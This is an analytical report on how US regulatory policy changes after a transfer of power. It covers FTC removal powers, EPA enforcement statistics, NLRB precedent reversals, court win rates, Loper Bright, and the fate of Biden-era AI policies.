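The FTC Act let a president remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump claimed none of these when he removed the two Democrats, Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld these protections for the FTC. The Supreme Court then let the removal stand while it considered the case.

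On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC exercises executive power, so the president must be able to remove its commissioners at will. The Court did not extend this to the Federal Reserve, and it left open whether the ruling applies to some specialist courts. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out that the limit of three commissioners from one party now means little. A president can fire the other party's members and leave their seats empty, as Trump had done.

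*Slaughter* lets a new president remove opponents on the first day, which shortens the wait for a majority, often the longest part of a reversal. After Trump first took office in 2017, the FTC had one member from each party for most of the next 15 months. Biden got a majority after five months, and the commission withdrew the 2015 policy about two weeks later. In 2025 Trump had a majority after two months. With the power to remove commissioners, Biden could have broken the FCC's long tie at once.

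Past reversal rates for commissions may therefore understate how soon the next reversals will come. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), expects more volatility between administrations. Lawyers at Wiley make a similar point about enforcement in the Law360 article *FTC's Changing Model Raises Questions About Its Mission*. The effect should be largest for guidance, consent orders and the choice of cases, and smaller for rules, which still require a full repeal process. New leaders also don't always reverse what they can. Ferguson kept the 2023 merger guidelines, although within weeks he was free to drop them.

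Removing commissioners is easier than replacing them. Trump could act quickly in 2025 because two Republicans already sat on the FTC. By June 2026 the commission had two members, both Republican. If no Democrat joins before January 2029, a Democratic president could dismiss every commissioner on the first day but would have nobody to run the agency until the Senate confirmed a replacement, because federal law doesn't allow acting commissioners.

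Democrats will have a Senate majority from January 2027, and *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026) lists confirmation votes among the powers they have gained. They could refuse to confirm more Republicans until Trump nominates Democrats as well, but they could not stop him from firing those Democrats afterwards.

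## How much does enforcement change when the law stays the same?

The Justice Department filed 16 civil lawsuits against polluters on the EPA's behalf in the first year of Trump's second term, compared with 67 in Biden's first year, under almost the same statutes. A count of repeals would not include this drop. Both figures come from *Declining Environmental Enforcement in Trump's Second Term* (2026), a review of court records by the Environmental Integrity Project, an advocacy group.

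Enforcing an environmental rule involves a series of decisions. Inspectors choose which plants to visit. If they find a violation, the EPA can send a warning, open its own administrative case, or refer a serious violation to the Justice Department, which can sue. Most cases end in a settlement that sets a penalty, a list of repairs or both. New officials can order fewer inspections, approve fewer cases, accept smaller penalties or cut enforcement staff.

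Cuts at each step of enforcement multiply. Suppose a plant that breaks a rule has a 20% chance of an inspection each year, a quarter of those inspections lead to a case, and the average penalty is $400,000. The expected penalty is $20,000 a year. If officials halve all three numbers, the expected penalty falls to $2,500 a year, although the rule is the same.

The second Trump administration has used most of these methods. On March 12, 2025, the EPA's acting enforcement chief told staff to get a political appointee's approval before any action that would "unduly burden" energy production. A memo that December gave advising firms priority over enforcement, required approval for most monitoring and outside audits, and banned settlements that pay for projects in affected communities. The Justice Department's environment division lost more than a quarter of its workforce (Drugmand, 2026, *DOJ's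 Environmental Enforcement Arm Has Been Captured by Industry, Critics Say*). In June 2026 the administration said it would replace "environment" in the division's name with "energy".

The usual time limit for federal civil penalties is five years, so a later administration could still bring a case in 2030 over a violation in 2026. Several environmental laws also let private citizens sue polluters. The Justice Department has begun to oppose these suits while retreating from its own pollution cases, as King (2026) reports in *DOJ hits citizen enforcement as it retreats from pollution cases*.

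### What the classic studies found

Political scientists began to measure these shifts in the 1980s. Terry Moe's *Regulatory Performance and Presidential Administration* (1982) compared the work of three commissions under successive presidents: the FTC, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between unions and employers. Moe found that their behaviour varied systematically between administrations, even though Congress had designed the commissions to be independent and their members served fixed terms.

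*Principals, Bureaucrats, and Responsiveness in Clean Air Enforcements* (Wood 1988) found more resistance at the EPA, which has no such independence. It used monthly figures on air-pollution monitoring and enforcement from 1977 to 1985 to test whether they shifted at particular political events. The sequence described here comes from Wikisum's unofficial student notes on the paper. Enforcement rose when Reagan took office, apparently because staff expected cuts and hurried to finish cases. It stayed high for months under hostile new leaders and fell only when budget cuts approved by Congress took effect in the autumn of 1981. After the EPA's administrator resigned in March 1983, under investigation by Congress, enforcement returned to its 1980 level and kept rising.

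Reagan's officials therefore waited about eight months for a decline that lasted about a year and a half. When Wood added up the monthly figures by year, the EPA appeared to have done what Reagan wanted. Annual counts, which are all that most agencies publish, can hide both a delay and a rebound.

In *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (1991), Wood and Richard Waterman followed the output of seven agencies through the late Carter and early Reagan years and found that all seven responded to political pressure. In five of them, output shifted immediately after a change in the agency's leadership. Appointments mattered more than budgets, new laws or signals from Congress.

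Both studies focus on the same change of administration, so they are better evidence that a determined president can change enforcement than of how much the average president does. They also left open which agencies can resist, and *Testing the theoretical determinants of political control* notes that researchers made little progress on that question afterwards. Wood attributed the EPA's resistance to its ample resources and to staff who were eager to use them. By early 2026 the agency had lost about a third of its staff, which may be why enforcement declined so much sooner this time.

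### The EPA's cases and penalties since 2013

The Environmental Integrity Project compared the same period in four presidential terms. Its figures for lawsuits cover a full year from the inauguration, but its administrative figures run only to September 30, the end of the government's fiscal year.

| First year of term | Lawsuits filed | Lawsuits settled | Administrative cases settled | Administrative penalties, 2025 dollars |
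|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2013 | 127 | 186 | 1,801 | $55.5 million |
| Trump, 2017 | 86 | 115 | 1,433 | $45.8 million |
| Biden, 2021 | 67 | 112 | 1,218 | $48.7 million |
| Trump, 2025 | 16 | 40 | 1,648 | $40.9 million |

Lawsuits fell sharply in 2025, but administrative cases rose, and the EPA emphasizes the increase. According to its *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results Report* (2026), the agency concluded 2,127 civil cases in fiscal 2025, the most in nine years. Jeffrey Hall, who runs its enforcement office, told reporters that critics wrongly think economic growth and enforcement are incompatible (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Touts Environmental Enforcement It Says Surpasses Biden*, 2026).

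Much of the rise came from paperwork. The EPA concluded more than 300 cases about lists of water pipes that utilities had to submit under a lead rule issued in 2021. The Environmental Integrity Project's figures for full fiscal years show drinking-water cases rising from 152 in 2021 to 556 in 2025. Without drinking-water cases, the total rose only from 1,330 to 1,444, and it was 1,672 in 2017. Failing to submit a list is a violation, but correcting it usually costs a utility far less than installing new pollution controls costs a refinery.

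Penalties also became smaller and rarer. Half of the administrative cases settled under Trump in 2025 included a penalty, compared with 59% under Biden in 2021 and 66% under Trump in 2017. Sellers, Barrett and colleagues (2026) found in *Making America Polluted Again* that the median penalty in newly filed administrative cases fell from $5,000 in 2024 to about $2,090 in 2025. Their figures come from the EPA's database, though they work with EDGI, a network of researchers who monitor federal environmental data and strongly criticise the administration.

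The total value of penalties is a poor measure of how much enforcement changes, because one case can account for most of a year's total. The EPA assessed $7.86 billion in fiscal 2016, mostly from BP's settlement over the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and $90 million the next year. In fiscal 2025 it assessed $652 million, of which $449 million came from Hino Motors, a truck maker that had falsified emissions data.

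The EPA's criminal programme charged 156 defendants in fiscal 2025, the most since 2016. That is the best evidence against a general retreat in enforcement, but it is hard to check because, according to EDGI, the agency no longer publishes data on individual criminal cases.

### How much of the decline came from the turnover?

Lawsuits were already falling before 2025, under presidents of both parties. Sellers and colleagues found that the number peaked at 223 in 2009. It averaged about 90 a year in Trump's first term and about 62 under Biden, so a change to a Democratic president did not reverse the decline. Counts for 2025 vary. Sellers and colleagues report eight lawsuits in their summary and 22 in their detailed results, while the Environmental Integrity Project, which checked court dockets and excluded some routine cases, found 16. Even 22 would be the lowest figure in two decades.

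In the table above, first-year lawsuits fell by 32% between 2013 and 2017 and by 22% between 2017 and 2021. A similar fall would have left about 45 to 52 in 2025. The actual number was about two-thirds lower than that, which is a fair estimate of how much the new administration added to the decline. This rough estimate includes the effect of staff cuts and is based on only three earlier data points.

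Congress's budget explains little of the decline. Trump proposed cutting the EPA's funding by 55%, but Congress cut it by about 4% for fiscal 2026, after most of the 2025 decline had happened. The administration caused most of the staff losses through dismissals and offers to resign. Enforcement can therefore fall even when Congress rejects most of a president's proposed budget cuts.

Because cases take so long, a new administration also gets credit for its predecessor's work. Earlier administrations had begun 33 of the 40 lawsuits settled in Trump's first year back in office. Cynthia Giles, who ran EPA enforcement under Obama, calculated that the Biden administration was responsible for 93% of the civil penalties and required repairs in the fiscal 2025 results. She is a critic of the current leadership, but one would expect this pattern when a case takes a year or more to prepare. Fiscal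 2025 also began in October 2024, so it includes almost four months of Biden's presidency.

Changes in enforcement appear in inspections before settlements. The EPA reported 8,296 inspections in fiscal 2025, 4% fewer than the year before. Sellers and colleagues, who counted from the day after the inauguration to November 30 and included other kinds of monitoring, found larger declines: 14% for air pollution, 36% for toxic substances and about 40% for lead paint. They expect these declines to lead to fewer administrative cases in 2026, because many of the cases filed in 2025 came from inspections under Biden.

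### Merger challenges at the FTC

The FTC challenged slightly fewer mergers a year under Biden than under Trump, even though businesses regarded it as unusually aggressive under Biden's chair, Lina Khan. It challenged about 23 deals a year in fiscal 2017 to 2020, mostly under Trump, and about 19 a year in fiscal 2021 to 2024, mostly under Biden, according to the annual reports on merger filings that the FTC and the Justice Department send to Congress.

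These counts include settlements and deals that firms abandoned after the FTC objected. Khan's majority distrusted settlements and preferred to sue or to see a deal dropped, while Ferguson's FTC has returned to settling. In May 2025 it let the software firms Synopsys and Ansys merge after they agreed to sell some products. It still goes to court, and in January 2026 it persuaded a judge to block Edwards Lifesciences, a maker of heart valves, from buying JenaValve. For a firm planning a merger, the FTC's greater willingness to settle probably matters more than a difference of four challenges a year.

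### The labour board

The National Labor Relations Board reverses itself more often than any other agency discussed here. Congress passed its statute in 1935 and last made major changes to it in 1959. The board makes most of its policy by deciding cases, so a new majority can overturn an old decision in the next suitable case without a proposal or public comment. Its five members serve staggered five-year terms, and by custom the president's party holds three seats.

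Presidents have used those seats to change the Labor Board's direction. Reagan's nominees were more hostile to unions than anyone business groups had suggested, according to Wikisum's *Moe*, student notes on a 1987 article by Terry Moe. By 1985 the law professor Samuel Estreicher had published an article called *Policy Oscillation at the Labor Board*.

The table follows three questions that the board has answered repeatedly. The first is when a company counts as a joint employer, which must bargain with workers formally employed by another firm, such as a staffing agency. The second is whether graduate students who teach or do research at private universities are employees with a right to unionise. The third is how easily a firm can treat workers as independent contractors, who have no such right. The last column gives the number of months since the presidency last changed parties.

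| Question | Year | Board majority | New position | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint employers | 2015 | Democratic | Broad definition | 79 |
| | 2017 | Republican | Narrow definition | 11 |
| | 2020 | Republican | Narrow definition, by rule | 37 |
| | 2023 | Democratic | Broad definition, by rule | 33 |
| Graduate students | 2000 | Democratic | Employees | 93 |
| | 2004 | Republican | Not employees | 42 |
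| | 2016 | Democratic | Employees | 91 |
| Contractors | 2014 | Democratic | Harder to classify workers as contractors | 68 |
| | 2019 | Republican | Easier | 24 |
| | 2023 | Democratic | Harder | 29 |

Every change went in the direction the majority's party favours. The changes have also come sooner after the presidency changes hands. The five before 2017 took 42 to 93 months, and the five since then took 11 to 37.

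Some of these decisions had little practical effect. The board withdrew the 2017 joint-employer decision after about ten weeks because one member had a conflict of interest, so it wrote a rule in 2020. A federal judge in Texas struck down the 2023 rule before it took effect, so the 2020 version stayed in effect. Republicans never reversed the 2016 decision on graduate students during Trump's first term. Unions at several universities withdrew their petitions in 2018 so the board would have no case it could use to reverse the decision. The board proposed a rule instead but dropped it in 2021.

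The best-known count of precedents overturned by the National Labor Relations Board comes from the law firm Littler and the Coalition for a Democratic Workplace, a business group. In *Was the Obama NLRB the Most Partisan Board in History?* (2016), they counted 91 under Obama, about 11 a year, with a combined age of 4,559 years. Both organisations had an interest in a high number, and the count can't show which party overturns more because it covers only one president's board. The board decides a few hundred contested cases a year, and most decisions apply existing law.

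In late January 2025 Trump dismissed the National Labor Relations Board's general counsel, who decides which cases to prosecute, and one of its Democratic members. An acting general counsel withdrew many of the dismissed counsel's policy memos on February 14. But losing the member left the board without the three it needs to decide cases, and it could do little for most of the year. When the Senate confirmed new members that December, Republicans held only two seats. By tradition the board overturns a precedent only with three votes, so its precedents stayed in place even though its prosecution policy had changed within a month.

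### How fast each kind of change happens

| What changes | Example | Time after the new president took office |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Labour board's general counsel withdraws memos, 2025 | 25 days |
| Priorities | EPA restricts enforcement against energy producers, 2025 | 51 days |
| New cases | EPA lawsuits fall by about three-quarters from Biden's first year | Within 12 months |
| Precedents | Labour board's five reversals since 2017 | 11 to 37 months |
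| Rules | EPA's reversals of four contested policies, first and second Trump terms | 13 to 39 months |

Enforcement priorities change in weeks because one official can change them with a memo. The number of new cases follows within months. Settlements and penalties take longer to change, since many come from cases the previous administration started.

The labour board's precedents have taken about as long to change as the EPA's rules, even though the board can skip public comment. The Senate has to confirm new members before the majority changes, and the new majority then has to wait for a case that involves the precedent it wants to change.

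## What stops a reversal?

A new administration can stop enforcing a rule within weeks, and courts will seldom intervene, but it has to defend a repeal in court if someone it harms sues. During Trump's first term, agencies lost about three-quarters of the challenges to their actions that reached an outcome. Lawsuits are the best-measured obstacle to a reversal. A rule's timing and statutory backing also matter, but there is less evidence about them.

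### The legal tests for changing a policy

The Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to strike down agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court has explained in two cases what this means when an agency changes a policy.

In 1977 the federal car-safety agency concluded that airbags saved lives at a reasonable cost and ordered manufacturers to fit either airbags or automatic seatbelts. The Reagan administration rescinded the requirement in 1981 because most manufacturers planned to use belts that passengers could detach. In *State Farm* (1983) the Supreme Court ruled the rescission unlawful, because the weakness of the belts did not justify giving up on airbags and the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. Under *State Farm*, an agency must examine the relevant evidence, and it may not ignore an important part of the problem or give an explanation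 that the evidence contradicts.

In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), a case about the FCC's tougher line on swearing on television, the Supreme Court held that an agency changing its policy must acknowledge the change, show that the statute permits the new policy, and give good reasons for it. The agency doesn't have to convince judges that the new policy is better than the old one, but it must explain itself more fully if it contradicts its earlier findings or if people have come to rely on the old policy.

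A new president's different priorities can be a good reason to reverse a rule. Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented in part in *State Farm*, thought an election was a perfectly reasonable ground for an agency to reassess costs and benefits. But the agency still has to count both. Suppose it once estimated that a rule would cost firms $200 million a year and bring $500 million in benefits. Repeal would then mean a net loss of $300 million a year, and the agency would have to show that the old estimates were wrong or explain why the loss is worth accepting. In 2017 the Bureau of Land Management postponed compliance dates for a rule on gas leaks from federal land. A federal judge in California found the delay arbitrary because the bureau had not weighed what the public would lose.

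In the best-known case of Trump's first term, his administration tried to end a programme that protected immigrants from deportation if they had been brought to the country as children. In 2020 the Supreme Court blocked the attempt because officials had given no reason for ending the protection itself and had not considered the people who relied on it. The administration could have tried again with a fuller explanation, but it had not ended the programme by the time Trump left office. A court defeat like this delays a reversal, and the delay is enough to stop it if the other party wins the next election.

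### How often agencies win in court

Before 2017, agencies won roughly 70% of the court challenges that researchers had studied. Davis Noll (2021), in *Tired of Winning*, collected 278 challenges to regulatory actions of the first Trump administration that had reached an outcome by January 2021. Agencies won 65 of them, or 23%. They did worse in the cases closest to a reversal, winning 13 of 79 challenges (16%) to actions that loosened regulation and 6% of challenges to delays.

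An agency won if the main part of its action survived the latest available ruling. Cases in which the agency backed down after someone sued, about 9% of the total, counted as losses. In May 2017, for example, the Energy Department abandoned a delay of efficiency standards for ceiling fans. Earlier studies left out such withdrawals, but excluding them raises the win rate only to 26%. The data omit independent agencies such as the FCC and FTC, executive orders, and unreviewable decisions not to enforce.

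Inexperience explains some of the early defeats, though agencies didn't improve much with practice. Their win rate rose to 25% by the spring of 2019 but was back at 23% at the end of the term. They kept skipping public comment and failing to explain their decisions, and the largest group of losses came from actions that went beyond what the statute allowed. The government appealed 38% of its lower-court defeats, and by March 2021 had won a reversal in only 12% of those appeals. Nearly half were still pending, and the Biden administration had little reason to pursue them.

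Judges' politics also mattered. Agencies won 45% of cases before judges appointed by Republican presidents and 16% before those appointed by Democrats. Even 45% was unusually low compared with earlier studies, in which judges upheld between 68% and more than 80% of decisions that matched their own party's preferences.

*Analyzing Major Rules in the Courts*, by Dimenstein, Goodson and Szeto, covers all 1,870 major rules issued from 1996 to the end of Trump's first term. Opponents sued over only 397 of them, or 21%. Courts issued at least one opinion on 320 of the challenged rules, and 49% of the 320 survived in full, which was the study's test for a win. The rate fell from 63% for Clinton's rules to 31% for Trump's. The rates for George W. Bush's and Obama's rules were in between, closer to Clinton's. By early 2025, courts had fully upheld about 40% of the Biden rules they had ruled on, although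 many cases were unfinished.

Opponents sued over only 28% of the major rules from Trump's first term. If courts had ruled on all of those challenges, and 69% of the challenged rules had failed at least in part, about 19% of his major rules would have lost in court. The same calculation for Clinton gives about 6%. Both figures are slight overestimates, since some lawsuits end without a ruling. They also cover every kind of major rule, but repeals of popular protections attract more lawsuits than routine payment rules do.

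Whether a rule survives in court depends at least as much on the agency as on the president. Opponents challenged 76% of the EPA's major rules, and courts fully upheld 36% of those they reviewed, compared with almost three-quarters of the FCC's. The EPA's rate rises to 62% if it includes rules that courts sent back for more work but left in force. A new administration that wants to repeal an EPA rule should therefore expect to be sued and to keep only some of what it wanted.

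The two studies' findings about judges appear to conflict. Dimenstein and colleagues found that Republican and Democratic appointees upheld major rules equally often. Their data mix rules from two Democratic and two Republican presidents, so if judges favour rules made by the party that appointed them, those preferences would roughly cancel out in the totals. Both studies come from New York University's Institute for Policy Integrity, where Davis Noll was litigation director, so a count by researchers with no part in such litigation would help.

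Opponents have also become more selective about where they sue. More than half of the challenges to Clinton's major rules began in the D.C. Circuit. Almost 40% of the challenges to Biden's began in the Fifth Circuit or in the federal trial courts of the states it covers, Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

### Trial courts and appeals since 2025

The number of lawsuits over the second Trump administration's policies passed 1,000 in November 2026, according to Goodman's *Milestone Crossed* (2026) on the legal site Just Security. EconoTimes reported in *Trump Policy Lawsuits Top 1,000 as Courts Block Actions in Many Cases* (2026) that challengers had won relief in 66% of the cases with a ruling. That figure includes temporary orders, so it is not comparable with the 23% win rate from the first term.

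The lawsuits against the Trump administration are also a weak guide to how repeals of rules will fare. Many concern immigration, universities or federal jobs. The EPA finished its largest repeals only in 2026, and the endangerment case is still at an early stage. The most relevant figure may be the number of cases in which judges have found the government's conduct arbitrary and capricious. Just Security's *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025) counted 68 by November 20, 2025, up from 52 two months earlier, so courts are still applying *State Farm* vigorously.

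*In First Year, Trump Lost Most Cases But Often Won Appeals* (Bayles, 2026), a Law360 review of more than 400 lawsuits, found that the government lost nearly twice as often as it won but succeeded more often on appeal. The Supreme Court sided with Trump in more than 75% of emergency requests over a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tracking Trump in Court* (2025).

People disagree about what the appeals show. Chad Mizelle, a former senior Justice Department official, told Fox News that appeals courts were reversing or pausing trial judges' rulings far more often than under Biden. The Contrarian's *Donald Trump Is Losing in Court* objects that a widely cited *New York Times* count includes temporary pauses as well as final rulings. It also says that three Trump appointees happened to sit on successive emergency panels in the D.C. Circuit, which tilted the numbers. Democracy Forward, which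 litigates against the administration, says in *How Pro-Democracy Litigation Against the Lawlessness of the Trump-Vance Administration is Working* (2026) that most trial-court victories against it are holding.

The Contrarian is right that a pause does not settle whether a policy is lawful, but the pause may matter more to a firm or a regulator than the final ruling, because the new policy operates in the meantime. If the case takes two years, the government has had its policy for half a presidential term. Courts are also better at blocking a particular document than at stopping a determined administration from pursuing the same goal by other means. Political Wire's *Trump Finds Ways Around Adverse Court Rulings* (2026) quotes a *Washington Post* report that judges have ruled against Trump at an unprecedented rate, yet the administration has repeatedly found other ways to get what it wants.

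### *Loper Bright*: fewer flips or more defeats?

Under *Loper Bright*, once judges have found the single best reading of a statute, a later administration can't adopt a different one. The Sixth Circuit hoped this would end the changes in net neutrality rules. But judges apply the same scrutiny to every new rule, including one that replaces an earlier administration's rule.

*Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) covers 91 decisions from the first 14 months after *Loper Bright*. Goodwin and Holm work for the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that favours stronger regulation. Agencies won 57% of the cases, compared with 77% in a well-known study of cases decided under *Chevron*. Results depended heavily on how the court approached the statute.

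| How the court resolved the case | Cases | Agency won |
|---|---|---|
| An older decision under *Chevron* had settled the meaning | 5 | 5 (100%) |
| The statute was clear | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| Congress had left the choice to the agency | 18 | 16 (89%) |
| The court chose the best reading of an unclear provision | 49 | 27 (55%) |
| All cases | 91 | 52 (57%) |

A win here means that the court accepted the agency's reading of the law, though a few of the rules failed for other reasons. Some of the cases have little to do with regulating firms, such as one about the phrase "crime of child abuse" in deportation law.

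The last two groups in the table differ in how easily a new administration can reverse course. In 49 cases the court itself picked the best reading of an unclear provision. Under *Chevron*, a later administration could have picked another reading, but now it would have to persuade a higher court or Congress. In 18 cases the judges decided that Congress meant the agency to choose, so a new administration can still change course if it meets the tests in *State Farm* and *Fox*. *Loper Bright* gives "appropriate and necessary" as an example of wording that leaves the choice to the agency. The Clean Air Act uses that phrase for mercury from power plants, so the EPA's finding on mercury could keep changing with the presidency.

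A history of reversals can now hurt an agency in court. Under *Skidmore*, a 1944 case, judges may still give weight to an agency's view if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time. A few courts have used the same factors against an agency that departed from its past practice, but the effect on results seems small. Agencies won 8 of the 15 cases in which judges considered these factors, about the same share as in the other cases studied.

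It is unclear whether the legal doctrine changes many outcomes. The study *Deference Realities* (2026), which goes back to 1875, starts from the possibility that deference doesn't affect how often agencies win. Judges who liked a rule may have upheld it under *Chevron* by calling the statute unclear, and may now uphold it by calling the agency's reading the best one. The cases Goodwin and Holm studied also differ from those in the older research, so the fall from 77% to 57% is at best a rough estimate of the doctrine's effect.

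In recent rulings on the EPA and FCC disputes described earlier, courts have mostly adopted the reading that gives the agency less power. In 2007, the Supreme Court chose the broader reading in *Massachusetts v. EPA*. If the recent pattern holds, *Loper Bright* will end some reversals by leaving the deregulatory reading in place, and a party that wants more regulation will need new statutes.

The ruling also makes some repeals riskier. Legal Planet's *Environmental Rollbacks* argues that the second Trump administration prefers sweeping legal claims to detailed technical ones, partly because agencies have lost the experts who would write the technical analysis. Courts still defer to agencies on technical facts but no longer on the law, so this approach gives up the agency's main advantage in court. But winning this way would also achieve more, as in the endangerment case, because a court decision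 on the agency's power would bind later administrations too.

### What an outgoing administration can do

An outgoing president can't stop a successor from starting a repeal, but can rule out the quickest methods by finishing important rules early, as Biden's officials did. Revesz compares the final years of the last four presidents who handed over to the other party. The table shows when the White House finished reviewing each president's last-year rules.

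| Final year | January to April | May to September | October to January 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush, 2008 | 22% | 33% | 44% |
| Obama, 2016 | 17% | 34% | 48% |
| Trump, 2020 | 19% | 36% | 45% |
| Biden, 2024 | 52% | 17% | 31% |

After White House review, an agency still has to publish the rule and deliver it to both chambers of Congress, and long Senate recesses can delay delivery. All 81 rules that the White House cleared in April 2024 were published by May 20 and delivered to Congress by August 2, before the look-back period began on August 16.

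The margin was two weeks, partly by luck, because Congress sat for a few more days than expected at the end of the year and so moved the start of the period later. Even on the earlier estimate of August 1, only one of the 81 would have been exposed. More would have been exposed if agencies had moved at the pace of previous years, since Obama's agencies did not get all of their April 2016 rules to Congress until September 6.

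Finishing a rule early also lets the president's own lawyers defend it in court. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit and the Supreme Court refused to block four major EPA rules, three of them for power plants. The compliance deadlines kept running, which gave firms more reason to start spending. But lawyers for a departing president seldom have time to finish the case. The median case in the D.C. Circuit takes about a year from filing to opinion, and opponents often have 60 days to file, so a typical ruling comes about 14 months after publication. An agency would have had to publish a rule by about November 20, 2023, to have an even chance of a ruling by January 20, 2025.

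When Biden left office, the D.C. Circuit had not ruled on any of the environmental rules cleared in April 2024. The court had heard arguments over the carbon limits for power plants in December 2024, and it paused the case in February 2025 at the new administration's request. Revesz concludes that a president needs to finish priority rules in the third year. Since a complex rule typically takes about three years to write, a one-term president would have to start most of them almost immediately.

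The early push did not prevent ordinary repeal, and the EPA has since repealed, delayed or moved to loosen at least seven of its ten rules from that April. But the push did gain time. It also left a future EPA free to write these rules again if the courts still accept its reading of the law, because the bar on similar rules applies only when Congress cancels a rule.

A **severability clause** states that if a court strikes down one part of a rule, the rest should survive. Biden's agencies used these clauses much more often, and explained them more fully, than their predecessors had. *Ohio v. EPA* (2024) shows why a clause without an explanation may not be enough. The EPA had ordered 23 states to cut nitrogen oxides, and courts had blocked the plan in 12 of them. The remaining states argued that the agency had never explained why its measures would still be cost-effective with so few states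 taking part, and the Supreme Court agreed. Agencies now try to explain in advance how each part of a rule would work alone, and to ask for public comment on it.

Severability can keep the rest of a rule in force when a court strikes down one part, but it doesn't stop a later administration from repealing the rule. It may even help an administration that wants to remove only the most expensive part, because the agency has already shown that the rest can work without it.

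**Regulatory precedents.** Biden's agencies also took more care to list earlier rules that resembled a new one. Under *West Virginia v. EPA*, courts are suspicious when an agency claims to find a sweeping new power in an old statute. A record of similar rules makes the power look less new and shows the consistency that judges look for under *Skidmore*.

### Statutes and the programmes they create

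Statutes last longer than rules mainly because repeal normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, which neither party has held for more than a few months since the 1970s. Political scientists have measured several ways a statute can change, including outright repeal.

Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan's *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (2008) examines how long major laws last before Congress amends them. A law's chances of being amended depended on the political conditions when it passed as well as those at the time of the possible amendment. *After Enactment* (2010), by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, follows the federal domestic programmes that Congress created between 1971 and 2003. Congress regularly restructured, resized and ended these programmes, contrary to the common view that they are permanent. A programme was more vulnerable when the partisan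 make-up of Congress had shifted from that of the Congress that created it. Jordan Ragusa's *The Lifecycle of Public Policy* (2010) examines the repeal of landmark laws between 1951 and 2006.

The three studies can't be combined into one survival rate for statutes because amendment, termination and repeal are different events. None covers the last four changes of party in the White House. But they do support a conclusion that matters for forecasts, which is that turnover in Congress puts statutes and programmes at risk, as turnover in the presidency does for rules.

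The 60-vote requirement also has a large exception. Congress can change taxes and spending by simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation. Democrats used it in 2022 to expand tax credits for clean energy and rewrite the credit for buying an electric car. Republicans used it in July 2025 to end the car credit and cut back many of the others. A law that pays people is therefore easier to reverse than one that imposes requirements on them, if one party holds both chambers and the presidency.

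A new administration can also weaken a statute it can't repeal. After the attempt to repeal the Affordable Care Act failed in 2017, Trump's agencies issued several rules that narrowed its effect. In 2020 the Supreme Court allowed one that let more employers refuse to cover contraception. The same year, the D.C. Circuit rejected the administration's approval of Arkansas's work requirements for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. Republicans later wrote a national work requirement into the 2025 budget law, so courts can't reject it on the ground that an agency justified it poorly.

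### Factors that change the odds

The table lists the factors that raise or lower the odds of reversal, with the evidence for each. "Measured" means someone has counted cases, though often for only one kind of policy. "Judgement" means the claim rests on a few examples or reasoning. The factors overlap, so adding or multiplying the figures would exaggerate their combined effect.

| Factor | Odds of reversal | Basis |
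|---|---|---|
| The presidency changes party | Higher | Measured for executive orders: 4.5 points more risk in the next term |
| One party also holds both chambers of Congress | Higher for recent rules | Measured: almost all cancellations under the CRA |
| The agency finished the rule in the look-back period | Slightly higher | Measured: Congress cancelled under 2% of late rules in 2017 |
| Members of the new majority have already tried to cancel it | Much higher | Measured in a small sample: 14 of 34 in 2017 |
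| Officials now in charge voted against it | Higher | Judgement, from FTC cases |
| Earlier administrations have already reversed the policy | Much higher | Measured in hand-picked cases: 11 of 12 at the EPA |
| Opponents sue over the repeal | Lower | Measured for one administration: agencies won 16% of deregulation cases |
| A court upheld the rule before its authors left office | Lower | Judgement |
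| A court has fixed the meaning of the statute | Lower if the rule fits that meaning, higher if not | Judgement, from a few EPA and FCC cases |
| Congress wrote the policy into law | Lower, less so for taxes and spending | Direction measured; size is judgement |
| The policy has effects that are hard to undo | Lower | Measured for executive orders: presidents revoked 21%, against 30% of others |
| Firms have already paid to comply | Lower | Judgement, from the 2012 mercury limits |

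## Which AI rules have been reversed so far?

Within 134 days of taking office, Trump's second administration had revoked, replaced, redirected or stopped enforcing five of the six Biden-era AI policies in the table below. The sixth, a rule for chip factories, is still in force, and the Commerce Department tightened it in November 2026. Colorado repealed its AI law and the European Union delayed much of its own, though political control had not changed in either.

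The table counts days up to December 5, 2026, starting when officials issued or signed each policy. For federal rules and the EU act, the count starts when they took legal effect.

| Policy and start date | Instrument | Author | Fate | Days survived | Caused by turnover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI order, October 30, 2023 | Executive order | Biden | Revoked January 20, 2025 | 448 | Yes |
| AI Safety Institute, November 1, 2023 | Agency programme | Biden's Commerce Department | Renamed and redirected June 3, 2025 | 580 | Yes |
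| Agencies' use of AI, March 28, 2024 | White House memorandum | Biden's budget office | Replaced April 3, 2025 | 371 | Yes |
| Colorado AI Act, May 17, 2024 | State statute | Democratic legislature and governor | Repealed and replaced May 14, 2026 | 727, none of them in effect | No |
| EU AI Act, August 1, 2024 | EU statute | European Parliament and member states | High-risk duties delayed July 27, 2026 | 725 | No |
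| Agencies' purchases of AI, September 24, 2024 | White House memorandum | Biden's budget office | Replaced April 3, 2025 | 191 | Yes |
| AI Diffusion Rule on chip exports, January 13, 2025 | Rule | Biden's Commerce Department | Unenforced from May 13, 2025; mostly repealed November 19, 2026 | 120 until abandoned, 675 until repealed | Yes |
| Checks by chip factories, January 16, 2025 | Rule | Biden's Commerce Department | In force; tightened November 2026 | 688 so far | – |
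| California's SB 53, September 29, 2025 | State statute | Democratic legislature and governor | In force | 432 so far | – |
| Order against state AI laws, December 11, 2025 | Executive order | Trump | In force | 359 so far | – |
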